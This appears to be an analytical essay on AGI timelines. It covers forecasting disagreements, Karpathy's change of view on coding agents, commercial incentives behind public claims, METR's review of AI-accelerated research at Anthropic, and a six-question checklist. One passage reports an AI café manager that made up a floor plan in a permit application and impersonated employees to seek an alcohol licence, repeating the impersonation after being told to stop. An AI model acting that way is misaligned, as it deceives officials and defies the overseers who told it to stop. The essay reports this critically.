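Forecasters disagree partly because they are dating different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one occupation, the one at which developers have the strongest incentive to improve AI, while the panel's AGI has to master every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that outdid lawyers, accountants and programmers but not therapists would not count as AGI under the panel's definition. The choice of milestone also affected the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts noted that questions about all tasks and questions about all occupations got very different answers.

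Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds that an AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. That is at least as demanding as the panel's standard for AGI, which is outperforming a 90th-percentile professional, yet the panel's median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

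The larger disagreement is over whether AI will speed up its own development. If AGI is 20 years away at today's pace, a single doubling of the pace would cut the wait to ten years, and a doubling every year would cut it to under four. People who expect this speed-up can accept the panel's view of how much work remains and still expect AGI before 2031. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters on this subject in a pilot study, because people who accepted the same measurements disagreed so much about what would follow from them (METR, 2025).

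Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that coding is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part as AI takes it over. The rest includes messy, long-running work that could take years longer to automate. Nobody knows how much of that work AI must master before it can improve itself without people. Wiblin moved his dates forward by about a year in 2026 and finds full automation of AI research plausible in 2028, but he still sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s.

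Running a café is the kind of messy work Wiblin has in mind. The company Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of one in Stockholm. The manager arranged electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and ordered the food on most days. But it missed some ordering deadlines, which left the café without coffee or food, and it bought 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. It made up the floor plan in an application for outdoor seating. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

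Many new cafés lose money, so the balance is not very damning. The impersonation is worse, because no employer would keep a manager who did that twice. Wiblin found similar results in office work. On AA-Briefcase, a test based on a month of product management or strategy work, the leading model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

Agents are improving at this sort of work, but Wiblin points out that nobody knows whether they are improving faster or slower than at coding. The AI Futures Project's dates are believable for much more than AI research if the improvement is faster, but if it is slower, agents could do nearly all of a laboratory's coding years before they can be trusted to manage a shop.

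Timing also explains a little of the difference. The panel answered in the spring, six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and its members may have changed their forecasts since.

### How much 14 months of evidence should change a forecast

In October 2025, Karpathy said agents would take about a decade. For our own calculation, we consider someone who was undecided at that time between a forecast with a ten-year median and one with a two-year median. We assume that under each forecast the milestone has a constant chance of arriving each year. The probability that it arrives within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/M), where M is the forecast's median in years. About 14 months have passed since October 2025, so t is 1.17.

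| What happened within 14 months | Probability with a ten-year median | Probability with a two-year median | Which forecast gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrived | 8% | 33% | The shorter, by about 4 to 1 |
| The milestone did not arrive | 92% | 67% | The longer, by about 1.4 to 1 |

Someone who first thought the two forecasts equally likely would be about 81% confident in the shorter one if the milestone had arrived, and about 58% confident in the longer one if it had not.

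Whether reliable agents have arrived depends on the threshold. Agents have crossed threshold (a), dependable help with coding under supervision, so forecasts that put this a decade away were wrong. They have not crossed threshold (c), an agent that can replace an employee, and by this rule the past 14 months slightly support the ten-year forecast for it. Karpathy's ten-year forecast was for something like an intern, which is much closer to (c). Whether agents have crossed threshold (b), unattended work on bounded tasks, depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 90% success rate is enough for sorting email but not for paying invoices. People who agree on every measurement can therefore revise their forecasts in opposite directions because they have different thresholds in mind.

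Assuming a constant chance of arrival makes early arrival more likely than it would be if several abilities had to be developed in turn. Karpathy named four missing abilities, among them computer use and continual learning. If developers had to supply them one after another, each with the same constant yearly chance, a forecast with a ten-year median would imply only about a 0.1% chance of finishing all four within 14 months, and one with a two-year median about 17%. Arrival in that time would then favour the two-year forecast by about 170 to 1, while non-arrival would favour the ten-year forecast by only 1.2 to 1. The absence of a digital intern so far is very weak evidence for either side. Even with a single constant chance of arrival, that absence would have to last five years, until late 2030, to favour the ten-year forecast by 4 to 1.

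The rule also leaves out progress made before the predicted system arrives, which is most of what METR measures. Someone who forecast ten years because time horizons were doubling every seven months should shorten that forecast after seeing them double in 3.6 months, even if nobody has built the intern. The faster doubling gives much less reason to shorten a forecast based on agents' difficulty with messy work or continual learning.

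The disagreement between the panel and the AI Futures Project will be easier to test. If the panel's 20% chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the years, it implies about a 3% chance before 2028, compared with the project's roughly 50%. An AI that can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 would be about 17 times as likely under the project's forecast as under the panel's, and the absence of one would be almost twice as likely under the panel's. The project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so the absence of such an AI would count against it only if nobody had done so.

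## Public reversals and commercial interests

Karpathy was using agents for most of his programming within about two months of saying that they did not work. In May 2026 he took a job at Anthropic, which makes one of the agents he had praised. Better tools may have changed his mind, or he may have been promoting his next employer's product. The order of events and his exact words help to decide between these explanations.

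### What Karpathy said, and when

According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy wrote on X in January 2026 that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming. He thought Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December.

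The same post lists many faults in agents. He wrote that anyone whose code matters should "watch them like a hawk" because they now make subtle conceptual errors instead of simple syntax errors. He said they build on wrong assumptions without checking them, do not ask for clarification, and may write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. After his October interview he had wished for agents that assumed less and asked when unsure, and by his own account they still did neither.

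In February he went further and said that coding agents had barely worked before December and now did. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example, a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the task in English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solving problems as it met them, and finished the job. He said the same work would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier. The Decoder described agents as having become "reliable", but one finished project is evidence that an agent can do a task, not that it does so consistently, since an agent that failed half the time could produce the same result. Karpathy added that agents still needed human direction, judgement and oversight.

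Karpathy sounded more trusting in a spring interview with the investment firm Sequoia. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent and "just trusted the system more and more". But Karpathy also said that reading its code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack", because it was bloated, repetitive and brittle. In one app, an agent had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which failed when a customer used two addresses.

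These remarks are less consistent than they first seem. A programmer may have stopped correcting an agent because it no longer makes mistakes, or because the programmer no longer looks for them. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

On 19 May Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic. Axios reports in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* that he joined the pretraining team, which is responsible for the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge, and would help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He said he expected the next few years to be "especially formative".

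### A sudden change of mind and a gradual change in the agents

METR's measurements do not show a jump as abrupt as the one Karpathy described. On its January 2026 suite, the 50% horizon rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, released in December. That is about three-quarters of a doubling in four months, which is fast but in line with the recent trend.

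Steady progress can cause a sudden change in behaviour. By the break-even formula given at the start, an agent saves time once its success rate exceeds the time needed to check its work divided by the time needed to do the work by hand. Suppose checking code takes 60% as long as writing it. An agent whose success rate rises from 55% to 65% then goes from losing time on average to saving it, and a programmer with many such tasks would move nearly all of them to the agent. Karpathy's switch is therefore good evidence that agents became reliable enough to save him time, but it does not show how far past the break-even point they went.

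### The decade estimate still stands

In October he was already using coding agents every day, but he thought an agent that one could hire like an intern was a decade away. The Decoder is therefore not quite right to present all this as a complete reversal by a man who had called agents useless.

Karpathy does not appear to have withdrawn that estimate. His January and February posts and the most enthusiastic parts of the Sequoia interview are about programming, and he gave no new date for the intern in any of them. They are consistent with the estimate because they concern threshold (a), dependable help with coding under supervision, while the decade was for something close to (c), an agent that can replace an employee.

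In January he said that intelligence, one of the things he had found lacking in October, had suddenly moved well ahead of the tools, integrations and working habits around it. But the gain was uneven. In the spring he marvelled that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program and yet advise him to walk to a car wash. He attributed the contrast to how companies train models, which works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and he expects those tasks to be automated first.

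He predicted a long wait partly because agents had trouble with the unfamiliar code that AI research requires. That reason has clearly weakened, since he now works on using Claude to speed up that research. He may well have shortened his estimate in private, but it would be unfair to cite him as having abandoned it.

### Whether the job explains the reversal

Karpathy switched to agents in December and said so in January, about four months before Anthropic hired him. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026), he had left OpenAI for the second time and launched a start-up for AI and education. He contradicted his own widely reported remarks, and he praised OpenAI's Codex along with Claude, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to win Anthropic's favor.

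This weakens the charge that he had a commercial motive but does not disprove it. People often discuss a job for months before they announce it, and a start-up that teaches AI also gains from public excitement about AI. Since May he has worked for a company that sells agents, so his praise of them is now weaker evidence than it was in January.

The belief could also have led to the job. Someone who concludes that AI is about to transform research has more reason to join an AI company than someone who expects little from it. AI companies would then employ many people who expect rapid progress, even if nobody adjusted their views to please an employer.

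A statement is weaker evidence if the speaker would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose an independent programmer would praise agents with 80% probability if they had really improved and 20% if they had not. For a listener who starts at even odds, the praise raises the chance of a real improvement to 80%. If a seller would praise them with 98% probability if they had improved and 90% if they had not, the same praise raises it only to 52%. An admission from the seller that agents had not improved would be much more informative, lowering the listener's estimate to about 17%.

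### Who gains from which claim

Companies that sell AI have the most obvious commercial interest, and it can affect their choice of words. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* links to METR's time horizons and describes them as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own". METR's headline horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, which engineers would not call reliable.

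Anthropic also reports there that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies about the value of their work, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Discussion of his analysis showed that if engineers once spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. For output to rise eightfold, the other work could have taken at most an eighth of their time. More probably, they also sped up the other work, or much of the new code is for experiments that would not have been worth coding by hand. The eightfold increase in code is then real but worth much less than an eightfold increase in progress.

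When a company sells shares, more money depends on its public claims. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion in July, and mentions a target valuation of $2 trillion for its stock market listing. At that valuation, a claim that raised investors' estimate of the company by 1% would add $20 billion. Listing documents also carry legal liability for misleading statements, so the sale gives the company a reason to be careful about what it puts in writing.

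Commercial interests do not always favour larger numbers. Anthropic's safety policy attaches a commitment to a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress, so an estimate slightly below two is convenient for the company. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR read, the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had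 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Safety advocates also have interests, since their warnings bring them readers, donations and influence, and faster progress makes those warnings more urgent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's findings on Anthropic as confirmation of what he had been writing for months and said he had needed to change his views only slightly. He may be right, and he had stated his position publicly beforehand, but a commentator who has long predicted acceleration has less reason to look for faults in a report that finds it.

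METR asks for donations, and its own account of its partnerships says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, and its reliance on donors gives it a reason to find its subject important. Its record on the first point is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's use of a small staff survey. On the second point, when METR (2026) surveyed people that spring about how much AI raised the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. Respondents as a whole estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR found some signs that the highest answers were too high, and suspected that its staff were more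 cautious because earlier research had shown how badly people judge this.

Critics risk their reputations if agents succeed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, made sound points about METR's chart in May, including that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He also attributed much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools, such as programs that run or verify code, and said this vindicated the hybrid approach he has long favoured. That may be fair, but few results can count against him if he treats failures as support for his doubts about language models and successes as support for his alternative.

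### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic has measured how far its staff's expectations of AI differ from those of US adults. For *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August. Those sample sizes, and the figures below on working hours and economic growth, come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey.

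| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| Think that AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

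The public and staff largely agreed about what AI can already do, and they agreed that unemployment would rise if AI did more of people's work. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of the labour market. When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median projected growth of the American economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference.

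Staff may be optimistic out of self-interest, since employees of a company about to list its shares have a large stake in its future. But if that were the main reason, they would probably have exaggerated what AI can do today as well. They may also be better informed, because they use stronger models than the public can buy, and use them more. Their jobs also differ from most people's, since so many of them write software. A programmer who expects AI to do 80% of the job and a nurse who expects 20% could both be right. The self-selection described above would produce the same pattern, and the survey cannot separate these causes.

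The gap extends beyond one company. Stanford's institute for AI reports that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the American public are positive about how AI will affect jobs (Stanford HAI, 2026). That comparison mixes hopes with expectations, though, and many of the experts work in the industry.

Anthropic's hiring and its use of agents help show whether it acts on these beliefs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. By August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. This is better evidence than a survey answer or a forecast, because a company that cut back on junior hires after overrating its agents would suffer for the mistake later. It is still weaker evidence than the same behaviour at an ordinary company, because Anthropic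 runs Claude at cost and benefits from being seen to rely on it.

These figures are also mixed evidence of reliability, because they include an agent's hours whether or not it achieves anything. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so many build tools to monitor the agents instead. Some work that looks supervised from outside may be unattended.

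### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project made its largest revision because of METR's November study of Anthropic, so any weaknesses in the study also affect its forecasts. The study was partly independent.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline data requests and redact anything not already public. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

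Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

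METR also judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, a total of 1.9 then means AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The figure for all developers would give 1.3, and the lowest of METR's alternatives would give 1.08, so the public numbers are compatible with anything from a dramatic effect to a negligible one.

METR relied on other evidence to choose among these, and says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

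Outsiders can see some support for the claim that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but the choice of two instead of 1.4 depends much more on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are redacted, and Mowshowitz says the same of the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR says that it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

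METR knows what Anthropic redacted from the report and was free to say where the redactions mattered, but it is less able to tell readers about evidence that Anthropic never showed it. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers did not simply confirm their own expectations.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, extended the result. If AI doubles overall progress while training compute grows as before, better algorithms must make up the difference. For example, if compute normally provides a third of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. She used a range of two to three times. Algorithmic research requires both labour and computing power for experiments, and she assumed that the two matter equally, so researchers' labour must become more productive by the square of that factor, or four to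 nine times. She then raised this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which she thought was surprisingly close to her estimate.

The match is weak support, because staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and each step of the calculation could be done in more than one way. But large errors in the polls change the result less than one might expect. If staff overestimated their productivity gain fourfold and AI makes them only three times as productive, the same calculation, without the allowance for ideas getting harder to find, still gives overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

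None of this measures reliability. The index covers well-specified tasks whose answers a program can grade, and a researcher who tries ten ideas in a day instead of one can tolerate an agent that gets several wrong. The study is a reason to expect capability to grow faster, but it is evidence about dependable unattended work only to the extent that greater capability makes agents more dependable.

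### Six questions for a public claim

Claims about agents vary too much for a listener to trust or dismiss speakers as a group. Six questions help to sort them:

1. Is the milestone the same one that the speaker named before?
2. Is the claim dated, and specific enough to check?
3. Does it cut against the speaker's interest?
4. Did outsiders measure it?
5. Does the speaker report failures as well as successes?
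6. Has anyone changed their behaviour because of it, at some cost?

The table applies them to Karpathy's reversal, to Altman's January 2025 statement that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and to Marcus's May 2026 prediction that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. The index measures the share of freelance projects that an agent completes at least as well as a professional.

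| Question | Karpathy: coding agents now work | Altman: agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Marcus: Mythos will score under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same milestone | No. In October he meant an employee-like agent | Unclear, because the phrase has no fixed meaning | Yes, the index defines it |
| 2. Dated and checkable | Dated to December 2025, but largely personal experience | Dated, but "may" and "materially" leave it hard to refute | Checkable, with no deadline |
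| 3. Against interest | Mostly yes in January, much less since May | No | No, though he concedes large gains in coding |
| 4. Measured by outsiders | Not his own work, but METR and others found gains in coding | No | Yes, the index's makers have no stake in his being right |
| 5. Failures reported | Yes, in detail | Not with the claim | The agents' failures, but not his own |
| 6. Costly change in behaviour | Yes. He stopped writing most code by hand and says the skill is fading | OpenAI invested in agents, but it also sells them | None |

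Adding up the answers would be a mistake because the questions test different things. If the answer to the first is no, the claim may be true but irrelevant to the disputed forecast. A yes to the fourth can make the third almost unimportant, since a good measurement does not depend on who welcomes the result. METR's study of Anthropic only partly satisfies the fourth question, because outsiders did the measuring but the company decided what they could publish.

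Karpathy's testimony appears honest. It is strong evidence that agents became worth using for supervised coding around December 2025, but almost no evidence that they will soon replace employees.

Altman's claim came true if coding agents supervised by a person count, but not if agents had to work alone. He didn't specify which he meant, so we can't tell much about his judgement from the result. A forecast with a number, a range and a date, like Cotra's of January 2026, is far more useful even when it misses, because she could see within two months that it looked too low and say so.

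Marcus's prediction has held up fairly well. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 15.8% on the index. If Mythos would have scored about the same, his 20% was right and his 10% was too pessimistic. He made the prediction to support a larger claim, that agents could entirely replace people in only a few jobs for now, and Epoch AI's trials in October and November support that claim. They do not support his doubts about how long progress can continue, which would take several years to test.
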